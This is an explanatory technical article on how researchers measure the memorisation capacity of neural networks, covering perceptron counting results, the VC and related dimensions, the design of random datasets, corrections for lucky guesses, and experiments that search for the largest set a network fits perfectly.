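# Measuring how much a trained neural network can memorise

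## What memorisation capacity means

The memorisation capacity of a neural network is the largest amount of arbitrary information that it can reproduce after training. Researchers measure it in items (labelled inputs, sequences of text, facts or images) or in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. The information must be arbitrary so that the network cannot reproduce it by learning a rule. For example, a network that correctly sorts a million whole numbers into odd and even may have stored a million answers or learned one rule. If a coin toss decides each answer instead, there is no rule to learn, so any accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing must come from memorisation.

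A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network. The rest are biases, constants that the network adds to a sum; the formulas below count each bias as a weight. The network takes an input, such as a photograph represented as a list of numbers, and produces an output, such as the label "cat". Training uses a set of inputs, each paired with the label it should receive. A procedure called the optimiser repeatedly compares the network's outputs with those labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The network fits the labelled set when it produces the correct label for every input.

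### What a network could represent, what training reaches, what it holds

Suppose 1,000 inputs are labelled by coin toss. A network can represent those labels if some setting of its parameters gets all 1,000 right, even if nobody knows how to find that setting. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) calls this kind of capacity "representational capacity" and distinguishes it from "effective" capacity, which is what remains once training limits the settings the network can reach.

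The gap between the two is large in practice. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* that standard optimisers only reach settings that fit significantly fewer samples than the network has parameters, although many people assume a network can fit at least one sample per parameter. Theory has the same gap. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that a three-layer network needs only on the order of √N hidden units (units between input and output) to fit most datasets of N points. They proved much less about stochastic gradient descent, the usual family of optimisers. If it starts near a setting that already fits the data, it quickly finds a nearby point with much smaller error, but they don't show how it would get near such a setting.

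How much one trained network stores about one dataset is a separate question. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide a model's knowledge into information about the particular dataset and information about the process that generated it, and count only information about the dataset as memorisation. Uniformly random data has no process to learn, so everything the model knows about it is memorised. They trained models on larger and larger random datasets until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models.

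As a made-up example of the three quantities, a network might be able to represent any labelling of 10,000 inputs, learn any labelling of 4,000 with a given optimiser, and hold at most 500 bits about the labels after training on 500 inputs labelled by coin toss. Memorisation capacity here means the second quantity, unless the text refers to what a network could represent. All three concern memory in the parameters, which differs from a network's memory of its recent inputs, held in its activations (the temporary values its units compute while it runs). Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) measured the two kinds of memory separately in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*.

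### Counting what a perceptron can represent

Mathematicians can work out the represented capacity of a very small network, the perceptron with two inputs, exactly. A perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, each example is a point in the plane, and a straight line separates the points that get 1 from those that get 0. This perceptron has three weights, counting the bias that sets the threshold.

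A labelling assigns 0 or 1 to each of n points, so n points have 2ⁿ labellings. A network shatters a set of points if, for every labelling, some setting of its parameters produces it. Researchers also use "shatter" loosely when a network has fitted a single random labelling, because checking every labelling soon becomes impractical as n grows. Even 30 points have more than a billion labellings.

The number of labellings a straight cut can produce depends on how the points are arranged. Three points on a line have eight possible labellings, but a straight cut can produce only six because it cannot separate the middle point from the outer two. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that the points are in general position. In the plane, this means that no three points lie on the same line. More generally, with d inputs, no d + 1 points may lie on the same flat surface of dimension d − 1.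 Points scattered at random over a continuous region satisfy this condition with probability one.

For n points in general position, the number of labellings that a perceptron with k weights can realise is

$$T(n,k) = 2\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\binom{n-1}{l}$$

The formula goes back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli in 1852 and can be proved by adding one point at a time. If the perceptron can realise a labelling of n − 1 points, a new point can always take at least one of the two labels. It can take both exactly when a line that separates the other points correctly can pass through it, because a tiny shift to either side then flips its label without changing the others. Forcing the line through a given point removes one free weight, so T(n−1, k−1) labellings allow both choices. Hence T(n,k) = T(n−1,k) + T(n−1,k−1), and repeating the step yields the sum.

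Four points and three weights give T(4,3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. Counting by hand on the corners of a square gives the same number. Two labellings give all corners the same label, eight single out one corner, and four split the square into two sides. A straight line can produce all 14. The remaining two, XOR (the output is 1 when the two inputs differ) and its negation, give one label to each diagonal, and no straight line separates the diagonals.

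As points accumulate, the share of realisable labellings for the same three weights falls:

| Points n | All labellings | Realisable, T(n,3) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | 58 | 23% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 | 3% |

### Two bits per parameter

The 50% at six points is one case of a general result: for any k, a perceptron with k weights has a 50% chance of being able to fit random labels on 2k points. When n = 2k, the sum in the formula covers the first half of the binomial coefficients of 2k − 1. These coefficients are symmetric, so the first half adds up to 2²ᵏ⁻². Doubling this gives 2²ᵏ⁻¹, which is half of all 2²ᵏ labellings.

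For large k, the chance of fitting a random labelling changes sharply around 2k points, where it is even. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, the forerunner of a better-known 1965 paper, showed that nearly every labelling is realisable just below 2k points and almost none is just above. If randomly labelled points are added one at a time until no setting of the k weights fits them all, the number fitted before that has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get k heads. Its average is 2k and its standard deviation is √(2k), so a perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit about 2,000 points, give or take 45. This confirmed a conjecture that Cover's colleague Koford had drawn from experiments.

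David MacKay's 2003 textbook restates the count in terms of information. In his example, a sender knows the points and their random labels, and a receiver knows only the points. The sender trains a perceptron and transmits the weights. If the receiver can recover every label from them, the weights have carried one bit per point. At the limit, k weights carry 2k bits, or two bits per weight. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018) point out in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* that this figure does not depend on how many bits the computer uses to store each weight, so a weight stored in 64 bits still contributes two.

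Collins and colleagues credit the result to Cover and to Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist who published on the problem in 1988, and they state it for a whole layer. A layer of N perceptrons with N inputs each has N² weights and can map 2N input patterns to arbitrary N-bit outputs. Those outputs total 2N² bits, which is again two bits per weight.

Cover's argument applies to any family of boundaries whose equation is linear in the adjustable weights, including curves. A conic section in the plane, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, has six coefficients, so a unit that separates points with conics has a capacity of 12, provided no six points lie on one conic. The argument does not apply to a network with hidden units, because the network's output is not linear in the weights of its earlier layers. The limit also does not apply to data with structure. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*,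 give the example of two well-separated clusters, each with its own label, which one line divides however many points they contain.

### The VC dimension

The best-known measure of what a network could represent is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the network can shatter. The network needs to shatter only one set of that size. A perceptron with k weights shatters any k points in general position, since T(k,k) = 2ᵏ, but it always fails to produce two of the labellings of k + 1 points. Its VC dimension is therefore k.

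With hidden units, the choice of points matters greatly. Friedland and Krell (2018), in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how Koiran and Sontag arranged n × n points in a regular grid and tailored a network to it with only 8n weights. At n = 100, that is 10,000 points for 800 weights, or more than 12 points per weight. One would not expect the same network to memorise 10,000 points scattered at random.

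Kowalczyk's *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* (1993) quantifies the difference between Cover's capacity and the VC dimension for networks whose first hidden layer consists of threshold units. Like Cover, Kowalczyk measured capacity as the number of random points for which the network can realise half of all labellings. For the most efficient designs, this is between about one and two points per weight, much as for a single perceptron. The VC dimension of such networks is higher by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hidden units. Sontag's *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (1997) shows that certain smooth networks with P parameters cannot shatter some sets of 2P + 2 points, even if the points are moved slightly. So whatever the VC dimension of such a network, the largest n for which it can shatter *every*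 set of n points in general position is at most 2P + 1.

The VC dimension's other weakness is that it leaves out the optimiser. This doesn't matter for a single perceptron, because the standard training procedure provably finds a separating line in a finite number of steps whenever one exists. Networks with hidden units have no such general guarantee, so a bound on what they can represent can be far from the performance observed after training. Collins and colleagues found such a gap in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. The relevant VC bound rises in proportion to the number of time steps, but the performance they measured levelled off quickly.

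The VC dimension is mainly used to bound how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data, and a pessimistic figure is safe for that purpose. But it is a poor estimate of how many arbitrary items a trained network will reproduce.

### Random points instead of favourable ones

Friedland and Krell proposed two replacements that don't let the theorist choose the points. Both require the points to be in random position, meaning that no subset of them gives any information about where the others lie. (Strictly, this is a property of how the points were generated, not of the points themselves; in practice it means independent random draws.) The lossless-memory dimension is the largest n such that the network can represent every labelling of any set of up to n points in random position. The MacKay dimension is defined the same way, except that the network only has to represent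 at least half of the labellings. For a single perceptron with k weights, the two dimensions are k and 2k, so three weights give 3 and 6, the rows of the table where the share is 100% and 50%.

Friedland and Krell argue that the same figures are upper limits for a whole network, with k now the total number of weights. Their proof is weaker than their definitions, because it counts one bit per weight, for its sign, and treats the magnitude as only a scale factor. Three signs have only eight combinations, but the three-weight perceptron realises 14 labellings of four points, so magnitudes must matter. The perceptron result still holds because it follows from the counting formula. The extension to networks relies on adding up the capacities of the separate units, and theorems for deep networks contradict it. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*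 (Yang and Yang, 2026) constructs networks for which the number of memorised points, kept a minimum distance apart, can outgrow the number of weights as depth increases. One and two bits per weight are best read as a benchmark for experiments, and the networks that Friedland and Krell trained mostly fell short of it.

### Four ways of measuring

Experimenters who want the trained capacity of a real network have four main procedures.

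- They can search for the largest set that the network fits perfectly, or turn the search round, as in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), and look for the smallest transformer (the network design behind current language models) that memorises a given number of facts without error.
- They can train the network on more than it can hold and count what it retains, as in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), where the capacity estimate for each network size starts from the most bits stored at any of eight dataset sizes.
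- They can train the network to reproduce whole patterns, such as images, and measure the reconstruction error, the distance between each pattern and the network's version of it.
- They can show the trained network a cue, which is a part or a damaged copy of a stored item, and record how often it restores the rest.

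## Choosing the items to be memorised

All four procedures begin with a set of items, usually generated at random, with every possible value equally likely and no item depending on another. As with the coin-toss labels, any success above chance must then come from memorisation.

A language model can get better at predicting a training sentence either by storing the sentence or by learning the language, so better prediction of ordinary text doesn't show how much the model has stored. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) point out in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that nobody knows the true probability of a natural sentence, so there is no baseline for measuring storage. Random tokens provide a baseline (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model treats as one symbol). If each token is drawn at random from 2,048 equally likely possibilities, the best prediction without storage gives every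 token a probability of 1/2,048.

Each token has to be equally likely, as well as drawn independently. If one token makes up 30% of the data, a network that always predicts it is right 30% of the time without storing any string. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that language models went through a guessing phase before they memorised random strings, and that in this phase they were more accurate on strings with a less even mix of tokens.

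Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, explain why a single fixed dataset is not enough to measure capacity, however random it looks. A designer could build the answers into the architecture, and the network would then reproduce them with no trainable parameters. A limit on capacity can therefore hold only across freshly drawn datasets.

Independent items can still affect one another during training. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks needed fewer presentations of each image to memorise random labels when the training set was larger. With suitable training settings, the same was true of images made of random pixels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers memorised new random sequences in fewer presentations if they had already memorised others. Neither effect can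 raise accuracy on unseen random items above chance, so the argument for random data still holds. But both effects are good reasons to start every run from a freshly initialised network.

### Bits per item

The information in an item depends on how much of it the network receives as input and how much it has to supply.

| Item | Free input | Network must store | Bits per item | Chance of a lucky guess |
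|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss label on a random input | The input | The label | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Random label from 10 classes on a photograph | The photograph | The label | 3.3 | 1 in 10 |
| Last token of a random sequence, 128 possible tokens | All earlier tokens | The last token | 7 | 1 in 128 |
| Fact with 16,640 possible objects | Subject and relation | The object | 14.0 | 1 in 16,640 |
| Random sequence of 64 tokens, 2,048 possible tokens | A start marker at most | All 64 tokens | 704 | 1 in 2,048 per token |
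| Colour image of 32 × 32 random pixels | A cue at most | 3,072 colour values | 24,576 | 1 in 256 per value |
| Membership of a set of 10,000 among 15 million images | The image | Which images belong | 12.0 per member | 1 in 2 on a balanced test |

A random label from C equally likely classes carries log₂ C bits, whatever the input. Collins and colleagues labelled random binary inputs by coin toss, so each label carried one bit. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* the label can be any of the V tokens in the vocabulary, so n labels carry n log₂ V bits. With 115 tokens, that is 6.8 bits per label. Attri and Guth assigned random labels from ten classes to real photographs and to random pixels. Each label carries 3.3 bits in both cases, but the random pixels were harder to memorise because a network still has to tell the inputs apart, even though they add nothing to the bit count.

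Only the targets need to be random. *Local Redundancy* (2026), which uses memorisation to measure how readily a network can still learn, proves that its lower bound is valid for any inputs if the targets are properly randomised. The choice of inputs affects only how tight the bound is.

A random sequence of S tokens from a vocabulary of V carries S log₂ V bits if every token is scored. Morris and colleagues used 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 64 × 11 = 704 bits. In *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks*, Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik (2024) scored only the last token and supplied the others as input. Their vocabulary had 128 tokens, so each sequence contributed 7 bits regardless of its length. The same number of memorised sequences therefore represents about 100 times as many bits in the first study as in the second.

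The figure of 704 bits is also slightly too high when every sequence begins with the same start marker. A network that has memorised N sequences can't tell which one comes next, so at best it gives each a probability of 1/N. This leaves log₂ N bits per sequence unpredictable, which for 800 sequences is 9.6 bits, or 1.4% of the 704. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights added to a frozen language model, and one adapter stored 98% of the bits in 800 sequences. The unpredictable bits probably explain most of the missing 2%.

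N facts, each with n possible objects, contain N log₂ n bits in total. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* gave each of n entities three relations and drew a random entity as the object of each, so N = 3n. The smallest set had 45 facts worth 3.9 bits each, and the largest had 49,920 facts worth 14.0 bits each. The number of facts rose about 1,100-fold and the number of bits about 4,000-fold, so a growth curve plotted in facts will have a different shape from one plotted in bits.

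The network has more bits to memorise if it must also produce the subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li generated fictional biographies whose random details (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun) total 47.6 bits per person. They drew the names from a pool of 160 million, and a model trained on N people must also learn which names are in use. This adds about log₂(160 million / N) bits per person, or 7.3 bits for a million people.

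Whole images carry the most information. The figure in the table assumes that every colour value is drawn independently at random from 256 levels. A photograph of the same size carries much less, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and nobody can say exactly how much less. If the network receives the complete image as input and has to output it again, it may also have learned to copy its input instead of memorising the image.

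### Marking a set of images

In a membership task, the network must also answer "no" to everything outside the set, including images it never saw in training. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, trained small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) to output 1 for n chosen pictures and 0 for the rest of a collection of N = 15 million. The number of possible choices is "N choose n", so to specify one of them takes

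$$\log_2\binom{N}{n} \approx n\log_2\frac{N}{n} + \frac{n}{\ln 2}$$

bits when n is much smaller than N. For 10,000 pictures this is about 120,000 bits, or 12.0 per picture. For 100,000 it is 8.7 per picture.

They measured accuracy on equal numbers of members and outsiders, so that guessing would score 50%. On the full collection, a network that always answered "no" would be right 99.93% of the time if there were 10,000 members. Assuming that a network holds about one bit per parameter, they predicted that their network of 300,000 parameters would fill up at about 28,600 pictures. Accuracy fell gradually as the sets grew, and the decline came at around the predicted sizes. The 300,000-parameter network could identify 20,000 pictures with 90% accuracy. When it also had to recognise mirrored and slightly shifted copies, 18 versions of each picture, it identified 10,000 pictures with the same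 accuracy.

The agreement with one bit per parameter is weaker evidence than it looks. If the network is wrong equally often about members and outsiders, then at 90% accuracy it would wrongly identify 1.5 million of the 15 million outsiders as members. Its yes-or-no answers would carry about 2.5 bits per member, or 51,000 bits in all, while an exact record of 20,000 members takes 220,000 bits.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also trained much larger networks on sets of up to 100,000 photographs from a collection of 99 million. They concluded that the number of images a network can store perfectly is in practice much lower than its number of parameters. But even distinguishing 100,000 members from the rest of the collection takes only about 1.1 million bits. This is under 1% of the parameter count of VGG-16, the largest network they tried, so that run was far below the limit their own assumption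 implies.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Härmä and colleagues trained transformers on 32,000 sequences with 128 possible tokens. A blind guess at the last token is right once in 128 times, so chance alone gives 32,000 / 128 = 250 correct answers. In their data, the counts from overfilled networks were about 250 higher than the dataset sizes that networks of the same design could fit perfectly.

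Scores from chance also vary, with a standard deviation of about 16 here, so a network that has stored nothing will nearly always score between 200 and 300. For a smaller set of 2,048 sequences, the expected score from chance is 16, and Härmä and colleagues put the probability of scoring 40 or more by chance at about 3 in 10 million. A score of 40 is therefore strong evidence that the network has stored something, even though it is only about 2% of the set.

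Subtracting 250 removes slightly too much, because a network only needs to guess the items it has not stored. If it has stored m of K items and guesses the rest among T options, it will get about c = m + (K − m)/T right, and so

$$m = \frac{c - K/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A network that gets 75 of 100 coin-toss labels right has probably stored 50 of them and guessed about half of the rest correctly. Subtracting the 50 correct answers expected by chance would leave only 25, so the result also has to be divided by the probability that a guess is wrong, which is one half here. This division doubles the estimate for coin-toss labels, but changes it by less than 1% when each label has 128 equally likely options.

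Collins and colleagues correct for guessing in bits instead. If a network gets a fraction p of b coin-toss labels right, they credit it with

$$b\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr)$$

bits, which is zero at p = 0.5. For 75 right out of 100 this comes to 19 bits, well short of the 50 labels the network may have stored, because its bare answers don't reveal which ones are guesses. The method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses the probabilities that the network assigns. It still gives an even guess zero, and it would credit the full 50 bits to a network that was certain of its 50 stored labels and undecided about the others.

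### How many items to offer

If a transformer with one million parameters holds about 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues found for GPT-style models, it should fill up at 3.6 million bits, or roughly 5,100 sequences of 704 bits. A sensible plan would double the dataset repeatedly from 640 sequences to 40,960, which puts three sizes well below the expected limit, one almost on it and three well above. The small sets test whether the training works, since a network that can't memorise 640 sequences is probably limited by something other than capacity. The large sets show whether the stored total has stopped rising. The range has to be wide because the estimate may be far off. The small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* held about 0.8 bits per parameter, and at that rate this network would be full at about 1,100 sequences.

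Very large sets can be a problem because a training run of fixed length gives each item fewer exposures. In one series of experiments by Morris and colleagues, the model stored about 3.6 million bits for most dataset sizes, but only 2.95 million with 4 million sequences and 1.98 million with 8 million. At their standard training length, each of the 8 million sequences appeared only about 256 times. They expected both of the lower totals to rise with longer training.

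Tan and colleagues found a more severe form of this problem with a 550,000-parameter adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model. The adapter stored 98% of the bits in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200, but none in 6,400. Before the adapter is trained, the frozen model needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, compared with 704 under uniform guessing, because its predictions favour ordinary text. Bits count as stored only after the adapter has eliminated this 364-bit excess, which it never did with 6,400 sequences.

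The fewer bits each item carries, the more items are needed. Supplying 3.6 million bits takes 3.6 million coin-toss labels, or 1.1 million random labels from ten classes. CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that Attri and Guth used, has 50,000 training images, so random labels for all of them carry only 166,000 bits. *Local Redundancy* avoids this shortage in its vision experiment by using 819,200 computer-drawn pictures of rectangles and circles, with labels from 1,000 classes. These labels carry about 8.2 million bits, and the network has 5.5 million parameters.

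### Duplicates, unseen items and fresh draws

Duplicate inputs can distort a measurement in either direction. A pair with the same label counts as two items although the network needs to store only one, while a pair with different labels makes a perfect score impossible for any network. Duplicates can occur even in randomly generated data if the inputs are short. A set of 5,000 random 20-bit inputs will contain about 12 identical pairs on average, half of them with conflicting labels if the labels are assigned by coin toss. For random sequences of 64 tokens, the risk is negligible.

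Duplicates are a bigger problem in real data. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that 9.5% of the 79 million pictures in their source collection were near-copies of others, and removed them so that no picture could be both inside and outside the set. In the full ImageNet collection, one photograph of a flower appeared 72 times under different class names. Morris and colleagues had to remove duplicates again after cutting web text into 64-token pieces, because the cutting had turned 1–2% of the sequences into duplicates.

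Unseen items from the same source serve as a control. On random data, a network should do no better than chance on these items. If it does better, the generator is faulty or training items have leaked into the control set. Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 unseen sequences after every run on their small models and found less than 0.25 stored bits per sequence, out of 704. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels. The networks' predictions all matched on the training images, but on unseen images they were confident and conflicting, with accuracy near chance.

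Repeated runs should redraw the data as well as the starting weights. Morris and colleagues did both, with five random seeds (the numbers that start a random generator) for each combination of model and dataset size. If only the starting weights change, the spread of results reflects chance in training but not in the draw of the data. The reported figure also depends on how the repeats are combined. Härmä and colleagues restarted each run five times and kept the best result, which is higher than the average whenever the runs differ.

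## Shattering experiments: the largest set a network fits perfectly

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made random labels a standard test of neural networks. Its aim was to check the usual explanations of why image classifiers work on new images, not to find the largest set a network could fit. Zhang and colleagues gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels from the same ten classes and trained several standard networks with unchanged settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters, got every label right. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network got 95.2% of the random labels right without any tuning.

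So the small Inception network can memorise at least 50,000 random labels, which is only 0.1 bits per parameter, but the test doesn't show how much more it could hold. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can represent any labelling of n points with d inputs each. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what the Inception network had. Friedland and Krell note that the full capacity of such networks remained unknown. To find it, an experimenter has to keep enlarging the training set until the network can no longer fit it perfectly.

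### Every labelling of a small set

Friedland and Krell did this most strictly, using networks small enough to test on every labelling. Most of these networks had two to four inputs, one hidden layer of one to eight units and a single output. For each number of points n, they drew n random points and trained the network from scratch on each labelling. Swapping all the 0s and 1s doesn't make a labelling harder to fit, so they could fix one label and halve the number of labellings to test. If a run failed, they tried the same labelling again from new starting weights, up to 20 times. If any labelling failed every time, they rejected the whole set of points and drew another, trying up to 20 sets before giving up on that n.

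The number of labellings doubles with each added point, so the experiment used a random sample of them beyond 15 points. The paper gives the sample size as 2¹⁵ labellings, but the published code draws 2¹⁴ with one label fixed.

Their theory predicts that the lossless-memory dimension, the largest n at which every labelling can be represented, is at most the number of weights. With k inputs and h hidden units, there are h(k + 1) weights into the hidden layer and h + 1 into the output, or hk + 2h + 1 in total. The measured values for small networks were usually close to hk + 1, which is 2h short. When Friedland and Krell allowed more training iterations and tried more sets of points, they found three larger sets that networks with two hidden units could shatter:

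| Inputs k | Hidden units h | Predicted limit, hk + 2h + 1 | Usual result, hk + 1 | Largest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 13 |

Friedland and Krell checked every labelling in these three cases, so the sets are shattered in the strict sense. The longer search added two points without any change to the networks, so the usual results were underestimates. The gap between prediction and measurement narrowed for larger networks, but they attributed this to sampling, because a sample can easily miss the few labellings that a network cannot fit. The MacKay dimension, the set size at which a network can fit half of the labellings, was very close to twice the lossless-memory dimension, as they had predicted.

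The choice of optimiser mattered even more than the length of the search. Friedland and Krell used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss (the error that training reduces) as well as using its slope. Adam and stochastic gradient descent, the optimisers most researchers use for large networks, mostly failed to fit the same data. If Friedland and Krell had used only those two, they would have greatly underestimated the networks' capacity.

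### Estimating the VC dimension from training errors

An older method does not require the experimenter to find the largest set at all. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, proposed training a classifier on sets of several sizes, including sets too large for it to fit, and inferring the VC dimension from the errors. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, give the steps:

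1. Draw 2n labelled points and split them into two halves.
2. Flip every label in the second half and train the classifier on both halves together.
3. Measure the error rate on each half against the original labels, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this many times at several values of n, and find the VC dimension h whose theoretical curve best matches the average differences.

A classifier that fits all 2n training labels makes no errors on the first half and gets every original label in the second half wrong, so the difference is 1. The theoretical curve stays at 1 until 2n reaches h. Beyond that, with τ = n/h, it is

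$$\Phi(\tau) = 0.16\,\frac{\ln 2\tau + 1}{\tau - 0.149}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{1.2\,(\tau - 0.149)}{\ln 2\tau + 1}} + 1\right)$$

If h = 100, the expected difference is 1 up to n = 50, 0.72 at n = 100 and 0.29 at n = 500. The difference equals 1 minus twice the training error, which is the share of training labels that the classifier gets wrong. A difference of 0.72 at n = 100 means that the classifier gets 14% of its 200 training labels wrong.

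The method recovered the known VC dimension of linear classifiers, but the 14% is hard to reconcile with Cover's count. A perceptron with 100 weights has a VC dimension of 100, and it can fit half of all random labellings of 200 points with no errors. So the curve can't describe the best setting of the weights. Vapnik and colleagues chose the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically, and the curve probably reflects how well their training procedure performed on linear classifiers. With a better or worse optimiser, the same curve would give the wrong h.

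This is a serious problem for networks with hidden units, because optimisers differ so much on them. According to Friedland and Krell, Vapnik and colleagues themselves wrote that the approach did not apply to neural networks, which they called "beyond theory".

Variation between random samples can also make the estimate inaccurate, as *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* warns. McDonald and colleagues derived a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as the experiment uses more sample sizes and repetitions, but they assumed that the measured differences scatter evenly around the theoretical curve. A later review, *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection* (2018), says only that they "tried to prove" that the estimate converges on the true value.

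### What a few random labellings prove

A large set has too many possible labellings to try them all, so experimenters train large networks on one or a few random labellings and rely on a statistical argument.

Suppose that training fails on a share p of all labellings. The chance that it succeeds on all of r random labellings is (1 − p)ʳ, which is about e⁻³, or 5%, when p = 3/r. If all r runs succeed, the experimenter can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/r. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. For fewer trials, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/r).

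| Random labellings tried, all fitted | Share that training might still fail on (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.3% |
| 16,384 | up to 0.018% |

One success is weak evidence that a network shatters a set. Even 16,384 successes, the number of draws in Friedland and Krell's code, fall well short of proving it. They show with 95% confidence only that the network fails on at most about 0.018% of labellings. Twenty points have about a million labellings, so the network could still fail on as many as 192. Friedland and Krell also accepted a success on any of up to 20 sets of points, so their confidence was somewhat below 95%.

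Testing a single labelling is more informative than the bound suggests, because the share of labellings a network can fit usually falls steeply near the network's limit. By Cover's formula, a perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit about 99% of labellings of 1,900 points, 50% at 2,000 points and 1.5% at 2,100. Testing one random labelling at each size would locate the limit to within about 5%.

However, this method finds Cover's capacity of 2,000 points, not the VC dimension of 1,000. At 1,800 points, the perceptron can fit all but about one in a million labellings. An experimenter who tried a thousand random labellings would almost certainly find that the perceptron fits them all, even though the set is nearly twice as large as any it can shatter. When researchers say that a large network has "shattered" a random dataset, they have usually measured something like Cover's capacity, so the right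 benchmark for a perceptron is two labels per weight.

### The search for the largest set

With one labelling per set, the search has five steps:

1. Draw a small set of items with random labels and train a newly initialised network on it.
2. Check whether the network gets every training item right.
3. If it does, draw a larger set, reset the weights to new random values and train again.
4. If it does not, repeat the training with new random seeds. One success is enough to go back to step 3.
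5. Once a fixed number of attempts has failed, report the size of the last set that the network fitted.

Training starts from scratch each time because a network that kept its weights would have trained far more on the early items than on the late ones. The result would then depend on which set sizes the search had already tried.

Suppose a network fits 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 items but fails four times on 8,000. Its capacity lies between 4,000 and 8,000, so the experimenter tries the midpoint. The network fits 6,000 items, fails four times on 7,000, and then fits 6,500. The reported capacity is 6,500, with an uncertainty of up to 500 from the spacing alone. Eight of the 13 runs were failures, which tend to use the most compute because they run for the full training time allowed.

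Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call the result the effective model complexity (EMC), a measure they adopted from earlier work by Nakkiran and colleagues. After a failure they retrain with three more seeds. They also want to rule out the possibility that the network failed only because training stopped too early, so they require every run to pass three checks:

- The gradient, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights, must be close to zero across all samples. They set the threshold by hand for each type of network, after looking at runs on small sets that the network clearly fitted.
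- The average loss must have stopped falling for ten epochs in a row (an epoch is one pass through the training set).
- The Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction, must have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the optimiser is at a saddle point and further training could reduce the error.

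The checks can show that a run has settled in a minimum, but not that it is the best minimum, so the extra seeds are still necessary.

The Hessian check also depends on its tolerance. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and so put kinks in the loss. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) reports that in ReLU networks that could not quite fit their data, about 10% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were still negative when training ended. Geiger and colleagues could not tell whether the kinks were holding the weights in place or training had not finished. Such runs might never pass the check with a tolerance of zero.

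The maximum library size (MLS) of Härmä and colleagues is the same quantity for sequences of tokens. It is the size of the largest "library" of sequences for which a transformer predicts every final token correctly. The main difference is that Härmä and colleagues stopped each of their five restarts when the number of memorised sequences had not improved for several epochs, without checking gradients or curvature. An MLS result therefore leaves more doubt about whether a failed network was full or undertrained. They found this procedure more tedious than training once on a library that is too large and counting what the network retains, and used that shortcut for most of their measurements.

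Researchers also apply the two measures to different data. Härmä and colleagues used only random sequences. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured EMC on correctly labelled photographs and tabular data as well as on random labels. Only an EMC measured on random labels counts as a memorisation capacity.

### The smallest network that fits a fixed set

Another way to search is to fix the data and shrink the network. Geiger and colleagues took P random points with coin-toss labels and started with a network wide enough to fit them. They then narrowed the hidden layers, without changing how many there were, until the network could no longer classify every point correctly within the allotted training time. This gives N\*, the smallest number of parameters that fits P points.

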